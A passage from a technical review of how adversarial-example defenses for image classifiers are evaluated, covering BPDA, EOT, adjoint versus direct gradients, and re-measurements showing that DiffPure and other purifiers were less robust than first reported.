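For defenses that solve a differential equation, the adjoint method is another way to save memory. It solves a second equation backwards in time instead of storing the solution path. The gradient is exact in theory but depends in practice on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim tested the method on SODEF, which adds a differential-equation layer to an adversarially trained network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with direct ones. The underlying network alone had 53.69%, so SODEF looked like an improvement only with adjoint gradients.

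An exact gradient can still be useless if it becomes too small to represent accurately. If each update multiplies it by 0.8, it falls to about 0.0001 of its original size after 40 updates. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so uniform shrinking does no harm by itself. But if the classifier's own gradient is already tiny, the product may round to zero, and even before that, rounding errors can be larger than the smaller components.

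An input $x$ can have a tiny gradient and still have a small margin. If a purifier shrank every difference by a factor of 0.8 per update, any two pictures would end up within about 0.0001 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an ordinary classifier could no longer tell a ship from a frog. A purifier that works must therefore shrink differences only locally. Small changes near $x$ fade, but somewhere between the ship and the frog the output has to change quickly, and you can't tell from the gradient at $x$ how far away that change is.

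Reparameterization avoids differentiating through the loop. The attacker finds a function $h$ whose outputs the purifier leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then searches over $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the image generator. The defense's designers had differentiated through its whole search loop and, with no limit on the size of the change, fooled the classifier on at most 30% of images, though an unlimited attack should succeed on all of them. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's inputs and succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. However, the technique requires a purifier that leaves $h(z)$ unchanged, and Defense-GAN's imperfect search doesn't, so the table gives the result of a BPDA attack on the real defense.

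A simpler problem is that the defense's code may block gradients that exist. Croce and colleagues took one defense that purifies inputs in a single differentiable step and changed its published code only to let gradients pass through that step. Their attack then reduced accuracy to 12.6%, compared with the 65.07% reported in the original paper.

### Replacing a derivative with BPDA

If a step has no useful derivative, the attacker can run it unchanged and use an approximate derivative for it. Let $s$ be a differentiable function that approximates the defense $g$. One round of BPDA works as follows.

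1. Run the real defense on the current image $x$ to get $g(x)$, and run the classifier on $g(x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, at $g(x)$.
3. Carry this gradient back to the raw image through the derivative of $s$ instead of the derivative of $g$.
4. Take a PGD step on the raw image and return to step 1.

The simplest choice is $s(x)=x$. Purifiers aim to return an image close to the one they received, so the identity function is often a fair approximation, and step 3 then passes the gradient back unchanged:

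$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The forward pass has to use the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding. Even with the real defense in the forward pass, the gradient at each step is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

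Some substitutes approximate the defense more closely than the identity does. Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns the value 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros, and each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp in the backward pass. This BPDA attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, whereas the attack that the defense's designers had built for the encoded values left 50%. When the network was also adversarially trained, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

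In the two-number example from the previous section, the base model's score is $z_1+10z_2$, and the purifier sets $z_2$ to zero. The true gradient of the composed score is therefore $(1,0)$, but treating the purifier as the identity in the backward pass gives $(1,10)$. Suppose the budget limits the straight-line (Euclidean) length of the change. From $(1,0)$, a step of length 1 against the true gradient reaches the decision boundary. A step of the same length against the identity gradient mostly changes $z_2$ and lowers $z_1$ by only about 0.1. Every later step points the same way, so the attack needs a budget of about 10, and an evaluation that relied on it would overestimate the margin by a factor of about ten.

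With an $\ell_\infty$ budget the same mistake does no harm, because a sign step moves each coordinate by the full amount anyway, so the attack only needs the correct signs. If the purifier flips the sign of $z_2$, an identity backward pass pushes $z_2$ the wrong way at every step and fails at every budget, even though the flip is differentiable. The identity works well for the purifier that rounds.

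Results on real defenses fit this. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, and identity BPDA works relatively well on them. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, and BPDA is much less effective against them. Lee and Kim found that DISCO, a non-diffusion purifier built on a learned image representation, kept 47.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA but 0% under direct gradients.

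An attacker could also train a network to imitate the defense and use that network's derivative. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried this against a diffusion purifier and used about 2,000 GPU hours, much of it to produce example input-output pairs. The paper also attacked a weaker, nine-step version of the defense by differentiating all of it directly, which took two days on two GPUs.

Papers still use the identity approximation where it is a poor one. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a diffusion purifier for audio with identity BPDA because exact gradients are computationally demanding. It also uses identity BPDA against the simpler transformations it compares with the purifier. If the identity approximates those transformations better, the comparison favours the purifier, and the purifier's reported robustness is probably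 too high.

### Using intermediate images and shorter defenses

Some purifiers move every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of a gradient. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative of the update is therefore the identity (clipping aside), and an attacker who differentiates the real pipeline gets the same gradient as with identity BPDA. That gradient does not account for how the purifier responds when the attack changes the image.

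Croce and colleagues get more out of a loop like this by using the images that the purifier passes through on the way. They compute the classifier's gradient at each one and average:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\big|_{z=x_k}.$$

This pushes all the images along the path towards a wrong label, instead of only the last. It is an approximation with no guarantee, and it needs a classifier that gives useful gradients on the intermediate images. In a diffusion purifier these images are noisy, and a classifier trained on clean images doesn't give useful gradients on them. Kang and colleagues considered training extra classifiers for each noise level but decided it would take too much computation. They instead added a second loss that pushes each partly denoised image away from the noised image at the same point in the process. Because this loss applies partway through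 the loop, its gradient passes back through fewer updates.

The attacker can also shorten the loop. Croce and colleagues attacked a defense that takes 20 gradient steps to lower the classifier's confidence in all labels, on the theory that this changes wrong answers more easily than right ones. They computed the attack through a 5-step version, then tested the resulting images on the full defense. Accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 65.9% on images transferred from the base model. The base model itself had 63.0%, so the shorter surrogate was enough to remove the defense's apparent gain.

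A diffusion purifier is easy to approximate with a surrogate because its sampler can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Lee and Kim use such a surrogate when the full computation doesn't fit in memory. The surrogate's gradient is only approximate, and *ADBM* (2024) criticises surrogate attacks as insufficient for that reason. Checkpointing lets the exact gradient computation fit in memory, so a surrogate now mainly saves time. The final score has to come from the complete defense, whichever shortcut the attacker takes.

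### Averaging over random runs

If the defense draws random numbers $r$, one run gives the gradient for one draw. EOT maximises the expected loss over all draws and estimates its gradient from $M$ runs:

$$\hat g_M=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(F(x,r_j),y).$$

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the technique in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle. Their random draws were viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and the classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two.

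The typical error of an estimate from $M$ runs is $\sigma/\sqrt M$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the gradient between runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Noise matters for sign steps because it makes many of the signs wrong. If a pixel's true gradient is a tenth of $\sigma$ and the errors follow a bell curve, one run gives the right sign 54% of the time, 20 runs 67%, and 200 runs 92%.

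Each run is a full forward and backward pass through the defense. With 100 purification steps, 100 attack steps and $M=20$, the attacker runs the purifier's network forward 200,000 times for a single image, not counting the backward passes. Evaluators therefore keep $M$ small, which makes the defense look better. *DRIFT* (2025) found that, on its own random defense, going from 5 runs to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. At the larger budget, going from 10 runs to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6.34 points, so 20 runs may not have been enough.

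*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) found that its attack stopped getting stronger after averaging over about 16 runs, when it also averaged over 16 randomly shifted copies of the input. Either kind of averaging alone gave a weaker attack, even with 32 samples. No single value of $M$ suits every defense, so the only way to choose it is to raise it until accuracy stops falling.

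The attack should draw new random samples at every step. In the original evaluation of random resizing and padding, the attack used a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and the defended model kept 32.8% accuracy. A wider attack was dismissed as "computationally impossible". According to Athalye and colleagues, the fixed-set attack had overfitted to its patterns, and an attack with new samples at each step broke the defense.

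Randomness also makes it harder to know when an attack has succeeded. Kang and colleagues keep attacking images that the system has already misclassified, because a single error doesn't show that errors are likely. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that attacks should target the average output over all runs, and that an evaluator needs enough runs to estimate that average before calling an attack successful.

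Most defenses call for a mix of these methods. *SmoothShift* (2026) proposes a defense for models that take images and text, and attacks it using exact gradients wherever its operations are differentiable, a substitute only for one step that makes a hard selection, and EOT for its random settings. This attack partly circumvents the defense. In its comparisons with other defenses, however, the paper replaces each whole defense with the identity.

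*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) is more thorough. It differentiates exactly through every denoising call, using checkpointing, and keeps BPDA for JPEG compression. It also checks whether the attack had converged by running a longer one with an extra restart on 20 test pages from web shops. This lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and by 15 for another, so the main result for the second was clearly too high. Accuracy at a budget of 128/255 was still 30% and 35%. An attacker with that budget can turn any page uniformly grey, so unless blind guessing is that accurate, the attack missed perturbations that would have lowered accuracy further, even with exact gradients through the denoiser.

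### Three attacks on published defenses

Croce and colleagues had to choose a different approach for each defense. The three cases below all use CIFAR-10, and the base model alone has 0% accuracy under attack in each.

Closed-loop control adds corrections $c$ to a network's internal signals. For each input, it runs several steps of gradient descent to find corrections that bring the signals closer to patterns learned from ordinary images. Its designers reported about 50% accuracy under attacks on the base model alone, at a small budget of 2/255. They considered an adaptive attack infeasible because it would have to steer the corrections to zero and differentiate the whole optimisation. However, an attack succeeds if the corrections fail to restore the right label, even if they are not zero.

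The gradient has two parts, one for the direct effect of the image and one for its effect on the corrections:

$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}+\Big(\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}.$$

Croce and colleagues dropped the second term and treated the corrections as constants in the backward pass, which is a form of BPDA, but still recomputed them in the forward pass at every step. In their reconstruction of the defense, accuracy was 34.5% after 20 steps of PGD on the base model and 9.5% after 20 steps with the approximate gradient. Only the gradient differed, so it accounts for the whole drop. AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, then lowered accuracy to 5.6%.

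Self-supervised purification adjusts the image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. The defense takes five steps, repeats them for eleven different limits on the size of its adjustment, and keeps the best result, which makes it 518 times slower than the base model. The original paper reported 51.02% accuracy at 8/255, using single-step examples transferred from the base model. The single-step attack often beat PGD there, which is one of the warning signs from 2018. Croce and colleagues ran AutoPGD for 1,000 steps with gradients averaged over the intermediate images, and accuracy fell to 3.7%. They don't report results for identity BPDA with the same number of steps, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the averaging.

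The third defense, a score-based purifier called ADP, adds random noise to the image and removes it in ten steps, using a network that estimates which direction leads to more probable images. It repeats this whole process ten times and averages the classifier's outputs. Its designers attacked it with EOT and identity BPDA and reported 69.71% accuracy. BPDA was unnecessary because the purifier consists only of forward passes through a network. Croce and colleagues differentiated through the real steps, leaving out only the step-size calculation, and found that including it made no difference. Their attack, with 10 steps and 200 EOT samples per step, reduced accuracy to 33.7%.

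Lee and Kim later attacked ADP using direct gradients, with 200 steps and 20 samples per step, and measured 33.48% robust accuracy, compared with 66.91% under BPDA. The two groups' results with direct gradients agree to within a quarter of a point despite their different settings. Most of the robustness that ADP appeared to add came from BPDA's use of the identity in the backward pass.

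## Diffusion purification and its falling robustness estimates

ADP classified about a third of the attacked images correctly even under direct gradients. A stronger generative model might do better, and diffusion models, which many image-generation programs use, were an obvious candidate. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The base model, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 network, has 0% robust accuracy without the purifier. Later evaluations put DiffPure near 46%, and newer attacks suggest that even this is too high.

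### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to its training images. It does this by learning to estimate the score, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. DiffPure uses a diffusion model already trained on clean images and leaves the classifier unchanged.

1. Shrink the incoming image $x$ slightly and add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, which gives $x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$. The setting $t^*$, between 0 and 1, determines $\alpha$ and so the amount of noise.
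2. Run the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0 in small steps of size $h$. With $s_\theta$ for the estimated score, $\beta(t)$ for the noise rate and $\xi$ for fresh noise, each step replaces $x$ by $x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\,[x+2s_\theta(x,t)]\,h+\sqrt{\beta(t)h}\;\xi$.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

For this configuration, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1 and $h$ to 0.001, so each image takes 100 passes through the diffusion network before the classifier runs. They acknowledge that this is too slow for real-time use.

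The noise also destroys some of the information the classifier needs. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.03% at $t^*=0.075$ to 89.02% at $t^*=0.1$. Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy rises with the amount of noise up to about $t^*=0.2$ and then falls, because too little of the original image is left.

### Why it could enlarge the margin

On the standard noise schedule, $t^*=0.1$ adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43/255 per colour value, relative to the image. That is more than five times the attacker's 8/255, which is a reason to expect the noise to mask the perturbation. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike.

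The theorem doesn't establish how alike they are at $t^*=0.1$, and a rough calculation suggests they still differ substantially. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the image moves a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, which is about ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.17 in any one direction. The noise hides the change in any single pixel but not across the whole image, so the denoiser has to remove it.

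A perfect denoiser would do this well. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, cite a result for a purifier with an exact score: it returns an image $u$ with probability proportional to

$$p(u)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\alpha\|u-x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\Big),$$

where $p(u)$ is the density of natural images. In other words, it picks a natural image and favours those close to its input.

Suppose the attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, and let $v$ be a natural image of another class. Then $v$ is closer than $x$ to the new input only if

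$$\|v-x\|_2^2<2\,\delta\cdot(v-x).$$

If $v$ differs from $x$ by the same amount $d$ in every colour value, this requires $d<2\epsilon=16/255$. Photographs of ships and frogs differ by much more than that. This explains why people expected diffusion to increase the margin, but it isn't a proof, because the ideal purifier's output also depends on how probable each image is.

The real denoiser is a network trained on natural images with random noise added. An input ten standard deviations away, in a direction in which natural images hardly vary, is unlike almost all of its training data, and the network's score estimate there may be badly wrong. Kassis and colleagues base their criticism on this weakness. An attacker who differentiates through the whole pipeline can search for inputs that make the purifier itself generate a misleading image. Their theorem describes what such an attack optimises,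 but it doesn't prove that a fooling input exists within the budget, so experiments have to test whether one does.

### The adjoint attack

Earlier work on purifiers had mostly relied on black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Nie and colleagues instead attacked the composed function, computing gradients with the adjoint method. Here, the method starts from the purified image and carries both the image and the gradient backwards. They ran AutoAttack on 512 test images, averaging the gradients over 20 random runs at each step, and reported the lower of the scores from the attack's two versions.

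The adjoint method approximates the gradient of a continuous equation, but the defense takes 100 separate steps. The two gradients can differ even in sign. Suppose a purifier takes a single number and makes one step of size 0.1 along the equation $dx/dt=-x^3$, returning $x-0.1x^3$. It turns 2 into 1.2 and 2.01 into about 1.198, so its derivative at 2 is −0.2. Under the continuous equation, a larger starting value always leads to a larger final value, and the derivative at 2 over the same time is about 0.41.

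The adjoint method, with the same step size, starts from the output and evaluates the slope there, which gives a gradient of 0.57. An attacker using that gradient would move the input the wrong way. The method also has to reconstruct the path, and stepping back from 1.2 leads to 1.37 instead of 2. DiffPure's steps are much smaller than this one, but it takes 100 of them, and the errors can accumulate.

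Nie and colleagues checked their gradients on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, and the error shrank as the steps got smaller. But the score in that example is a straight line, with the same slope everywhere, so the check couldn't detect whether the slope was being evaluated at the wrong point.

Other attacks seemed to support the result. DiffPure kept 89.58% accuracy against adversarial images transferred from the base model and 85.42% against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Nie and colleagues took the Square Attack result as direct evidence that DiffPure doesn't mask gradients. But Square Attack relies on comparing scores, and DiffPure's scores vary from run to run, so this attack may have been weak too.

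When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, robust accuracy dropped to 39.86%, although accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher. They attributed the difference to the protective effect of randomness. It could also have arisen because their attack was less effective against a random process, in which case their original estimate of robustness was too high.

AutoAttack's standard version has sometimes beaten the version designed for randomized defenses. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites this as a reason to doubt AutoAttack on these defenses and uses PGD with exact gradients instead.

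### From 70.64% to about 46%

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with the same type of classifier, the same budget and 512 images. They replaced the adjoint gradients with direct ones, computed through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. They then compared AutoAttack with 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 runs at each step. The table adds the original result from Nie and colleagues in the top left cell.

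| Gradients | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Direct, through a shortened purifier | 63.60% | 46.84% |

With adjoint gradients, PGD appears weaker than AutoAttack. Better gradients alone lower AutoAttack's robustness estimate by only seven points, so an evaluator who changed one thing at a time would have missed most of the drop. Lee and Kim don't isolate why AutoAttack does worse here. A plausible explanation is that it adjusts its step size according to whether the loss has improved, and on a randomized defense some of that improvement is due to chance.

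DiffAttack, also from 2023, used a different method to reduce DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%. Kang and colleagues combined exact gradients with extra losses on the partly denoised images. These losses worked best when spread evenly over the whole process. In the same comparison, six other attacks, including two black-box ones, left DiffPure with between 70.64% and 83.37%, so before DiffAttack, an evaluator could have thought that many attacks agreed on a higher estimate.

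The match between 46.84% and 46.88% is probably partly chance. All six of DiffAttack's CIFAR-10 results on DiffPure are multiples of 1/64, which suggests the test used only 64 images. If so, the standard error is about six points, compared with about two for 512 images. The two attacks' results differ widely with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, where Lee and Kim measured 79.45% and Kang and colleagues measured 64.06%.

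*ADBM* gives a third estimate, 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure with 100 reverse steps. Its PGD attack computes exact gradients with checkpointing and averages over many runs. The estimate is within sampling error of Lee and Kim's, so their shortened purifier seems to have been an adequate substitute in this case.

### Attacks since 2024

Later work questioned both averaging gradients and testing each attacked image only once. In 2024, *DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, pointed out that averaging relies on most random runs sharing a weakness. If brightening a patch fools half the runs and darkening it fools the other half, the average gradient may be zero, even though either change would fool the system half the time.

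DiffHammer therefore looks for the largest group of runs that one perturbation can fool. At each step it does the following.

1. Purify the current image several times and record the loss and the gradient at the classifier's input for each run.
2. Estimate how likely each run is to be fooled by a common perturbation.
3. Average the gradients, giving more weight to the likelier runs.
4. Carry the average back to the raw image through one representative run, which saves differentiating through all of them.

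DiffHammer was only modestly stronger than ordinary PGD. At 4/255, half the usual perturbation budget, it reduced DiffPure's average accuracy per run to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% under PGD.

The number of tries made a much bigger difference. When an image counted as robust only if the system classified it correctly in all ten runs, accuracy under DiffHammer fell to 35.16%. Some of that drop comes from the ten-run rule itself, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 90.98% to 76.56%. At 8/255, attacks on 46.3% of the images succeeded against DiffPure in some runs but not others, and these are the images where retrying helps the attacker.

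Kassis and colleagues then reported faults in all the earlier implementations of exact gradients, two of which affect plain DiffPure. One is that evaluators had averaged over too few runs, partly because standard attack software purifies the copies one after another. Kassis and colleagues run them in parallel and use up to 128. The other is a rounding mismatch that arises with a widely used library for such equations. When checkpointing reruns a step, it may call the score network at a slightly different noise level from the one in the forward pass, so the gradient is computed for a slightly different function.

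Another fault affects guided purifiers, which pull the partly denoised image toward the original input. This guidance gives the input a second path to the output, which basic checkpointing leaves out of the gradient. Some newer purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only for guidance. The missing path is then the only one, so the attacker's gradient contains no information about the image.

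Kassis and colleagues report that once these faults are corrected, AutoAttack does significantly better than earlier attacks, even when each image is purified only once. They also find that the special additions in DiffAttack and DiffHammer weaken attacks, which suggests that the additions had been compensating for bad gradients.

The reported robustness of diffusion purification drops below 17.19% under a multi-run test. Some of the difference between this figure and 46% comes from a stricter definition of success, so the two can't be compared directly. The lower figure also describes diffusion purification broadly, rather than DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255 specifically.

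### Comparison with adversarial training

At 46%, DiffPure is still far more robust than its base model, which scores 0%. But Nie and colleagues had claimed that it beat adversarial training, and that claim no longer holds. In their comparison, the best WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra data scored 65.24% on the same 512 images. That is more than five points below the earlier estimate for DiffPure, 70.64%, but almost twenty points above the current one. The model that Bunzel found at the top of RobustBench scored 75.28%, nearly thirty points above DiffPure, although it uses a different network.

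Purification doesn't necessarily help a model that is already robust, either. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained classifier, but Lee and Kim tested the same combination with their stronger attack and found that purification reduced robustness. One such classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy on its own, 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier at $t^*=0.1$ and 52.97% at $t^*=0.2$. An attacker can exploit the purifier's errors as well as the classifier's, and here the purifier evidently added more weaknesses than it removed.

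### What defenders can answer

The best argument for purification is that it doesn't depend on a particular kind of attack. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a ResNet-50 image classifier adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. They also tested both against StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. Under StAdv, the adversarially trained network had 4.8% accuracy and DiffPure had 55.0%.

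That 55.0% depends on the same flawed gradients as the original headline figure. If it fell by the same third, it would be about 36%, still far above 4.8% but below the 46.4% of a network trained against a broad family of visually small changes. That network was also trained without StAdv. Under a better attack, diffusion purification would probably still be more robust than narrow adversarial training, but it might not be more robust than the broader training.

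Lee and Kim also built a better purifier, which purifies each image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and combines ten such runs. Its robust accuracy was 55.82%, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure in the same configuration, but it needs about 4,700 passes through the diffusion network per image instead of 100. The attack on it used a shortened version of the purifier, and nobody had checked this approximation against exact gradients for a defense this long.

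On ImageNet at 4/255, the same purifier had 42.15% robust accuracy, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network in that test. This three-point lead is weak evidence that the purifier is more robust, because Lee and Kim attacked it with only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. In the same test they measured 38.71% for DiffPure, while Kang and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 28.13%.

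Weak attacks can also lead designers to adopt changes that make a defense less robust. GDMP is a guided purifier that keeps its output similar to its input to preserve the picture's content. One form of guidance raised accuracy on unaltered images from 87.70% to 93.75%. Robust accuracy barely changed under BPDA (75.23% without guidance, 74.02% with it), but under Lee and Kim's attack, guidance lowered it from 38.44% to 6.88%. An output that stays closer to the attacked image probably keeps more of the attack.

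Kassis and colleagues propose a more modest repair that purifies several copies of the input and returns the majority label. This removes much of the attacker's advantage from retrying and recovers part of the robustness lost to ordinary budgeted attacks. They also describe an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels and brings robustness close to zero even with the vote. They contrast these changes with the usual budgeted ones, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 8/255 figures.

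New purifiers continue to appear, including *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the finding that the original gains were overestimated, and few people would now defend the 70.64% estimate.

About two thirds of that figure remains if each attacked image gets one try, but the estimate isn't settled. The three evaluations near 46% all predate the corrected gradients, and the corrected attack is stronger even on a single purification. So 46% is best read as an upper bound on DiffPure's robustness at 8/255, and the bound is lower if the attacker can resubmit the same image.

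## Telling a larger margin from a hidden one

To find out whether a defense enlarged the margin or only weakened the attack, an evaluator attacks the base model and the composed function equally hard and credits the defense only with the difference. The evaluator also reports how much computation the defense added.

Let $\hat R$ be the robust accuracy that an attack measures, $R$ the true value, and $o$ the amount by which the attack overestimates it. The measured gain is then

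$$\hat R_F-\hat R_f=(R_F-R_f)+(o_F-o_f).$$

Only the first bracket is real robustness. AutoAttack usually keeps $o_f$ small for an ordinary network, but long loops, random draws and missing derivatives tend to make $o_F$ larger, so a measured gain is more likely to be too high than too low. The measured gain of the score-based purifier ADP fell from 69.7 points to 33.7 under a better attack, so $o_F$ accounted for at least 36 points of the first figure.

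To attack both systems equally hard, the evaluator keeps the images, the perturbation budget and the level of access the same, but uses the best attack they can build for each system. For the composed function, this includes trying the images that fool the base model, which takes almost no extra computation. An image counts as correctly classified only if no attack changes its label. Equal computing time would be a poor standard, because if a defense makes each step 500 times slower, an attacker who had 500 steps against the base model gets only one against the defense.

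The measured benefit of AID-purifier depends on the choice of attack. The defense uses a second network, trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, and adjusts each incoming image to lower that network's estimate of the probability that the image was attacked. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues measured 49.3% robust accuracy for the base model alone. With the purifier, accuracy was 56.0% on attacked images crafted against the base model and 43.8% under a direct attack. The purifier appears to add 6.7 points in the transfer test, but the direct attack is the fair comparison, and there it loses 5.5 points.

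### Nine defenses and their base models

The table gives results for all nine defenses that Croce and colleagues re-tested. Time is how long a defense takes to classify an image, as a multiple of the base model's time. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control.

| Defense | What it does at test time | Time | Reported | Re-measured | Base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
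| SODEF | Solves a differential equation inside the network | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 |
| HD | Lowers confidence in all labels | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 |
| AID-purifier | Makes the image look unattacked to a second network | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 |
| Contrastive purification | Makes altered copies of the image look alike to a second network | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 |
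| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the label already chosen | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step towards images that a second network rates as clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | +4.9 |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the network's internal signals | 59× | about 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | +5.6 |
| Self-supervised purification | Makes the classifier agree on two altered copies | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 |
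| ADP | Adds noise and removes it with a score network | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | +33.7 |

None of the five defenses with a robust base model improved on it, and four scored lower, three of them by two points or less. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing a defense and its base model on the same images reduces the uncertainty in the difference, because only the images on which they disagree affect it. If they disagree on 50 of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points.

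The evidence of harm is stronger for AID-purifier and SODEF than for HD and contrastive purification. AID-purifier also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, from 23.3% to 18.2%. SODEF lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 64.20% on a larger network, and Lee and Kim's direct gradients later gave an even lower accuracy for the smaller network. HD made almost no difference on two other base models (59.2% with and without it on one, 45.2% against 45.0% on the other). It is safer to conclude that HD and contrastive purification don't improve accuracy than that they reduce it.

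The other four defenses start from a base model with little or no robustness and appear to add between 3.7 and 33.7 points. Three of those base models score 0%, so the attack can't have overestimated their robustness, and any remaining error inflates the defense's gain. ADP's 33.7% is the most convincing of the four because two groups measured nearly the same value with exact gradients, but it is still an upper bound.

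A gain over a weak base model may also be the wrong thing to measure. AID-purifier raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 10.5% to 29.1% at a budget of 12/255. A longer attack reduced that to 25.0%. But Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training alone, so the purifier was partly making up for a badly trained base model. ADP has the same problem on CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained networks score around 60% or more without ADP's 176-fold increase in running time.

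Further controls help show where a gain comes from. Contrastive purification draws random alterations of the image, so Croce and colleagues repeated their attack with the random numbers fixed. Accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, compared with 59.4% for the base model. The purification itself therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about three points, and the randomness recovered two of them, or at least made the attack less effective.

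The same defense compares each image with others, which its published code took from the attacked batch. Croce and colleagues built a version that used separate images the attacker couldn't see. This version didn't improve on the base model even against transferred attacks, though the original setup had. The apparent gain depended on taking the comparison images from the attacked batch, which nobody would choose to do in a real system.

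Croce and colleagues also suggest that a defense's heavy computation could be a strength if it forces the attacker to do even more. Their attack on ADP needed 2,000 runs of the whole defense per image. That much computation might deter someone who has to attack many images, but it doesn't make the margin larger, and an evaluation should report it as a separate figure.

### Why the anti-adversary cannot help

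The anti-adversary defense alters the incoming image, in two gradient steps, to make the base model more confident in the label it already gives that image. This is meant to cancel an attack, which works by lowering confidence in the correct label. But if the attack has already succeeded, the defense makes the model more confident in the wrong label.

Write $\hat y=f(x+\delta)$ for the label of the attacked image. Raising the confidence in $\hat y$ leaves $\hat y$ on top, so

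$$f(g(x+\delta))=f(x+\delta)$$

for every $\delta$, and the composed function has exactly the same margins as the base model. With only two labels, this is a strict consequence. With more, a large step could in principle lift another label past the first. Croce and colleagues did see the label change occasionally, but such changes were rare and disappeared when they made the defense's steps smaller.

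The defense changes the attacker's measurements by making the model highly confident. High confidence flattens the loss and stalls PGD, just as multiplying the logits by a large constant does. It also hinders Square Attack, which relies on small differences in the model's scores. The original evaluation reported 79.2% accuracy using these attacks.

The RayS attack uses only the model's final label, so the model's confidence doesn't affect it. With 10,000 queries per image, it lowered the accuracy of both the defended and the undefended model to 66.6%. Images computed by AutoPGD on the base model lowered both to 63.7%. The defense's designers had noted that transferred images bypass the defense. They had also run a label-only attack, but it barely worked on either model, lowering accuracy from 88.0% to 86.0%.

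An evaluator can check for this problem before building an attack on the defense by counting how often the defense changes the label of images that fool the base model. A defense can make an image robust only if it corrects the base model's mistakes on that image. If it corrects 3% of the images that an attack on the base model produces, it can raise robust accuracy by at most three percentage points, even if other attacks show a larger gain.

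### Warning signs in an evaluation

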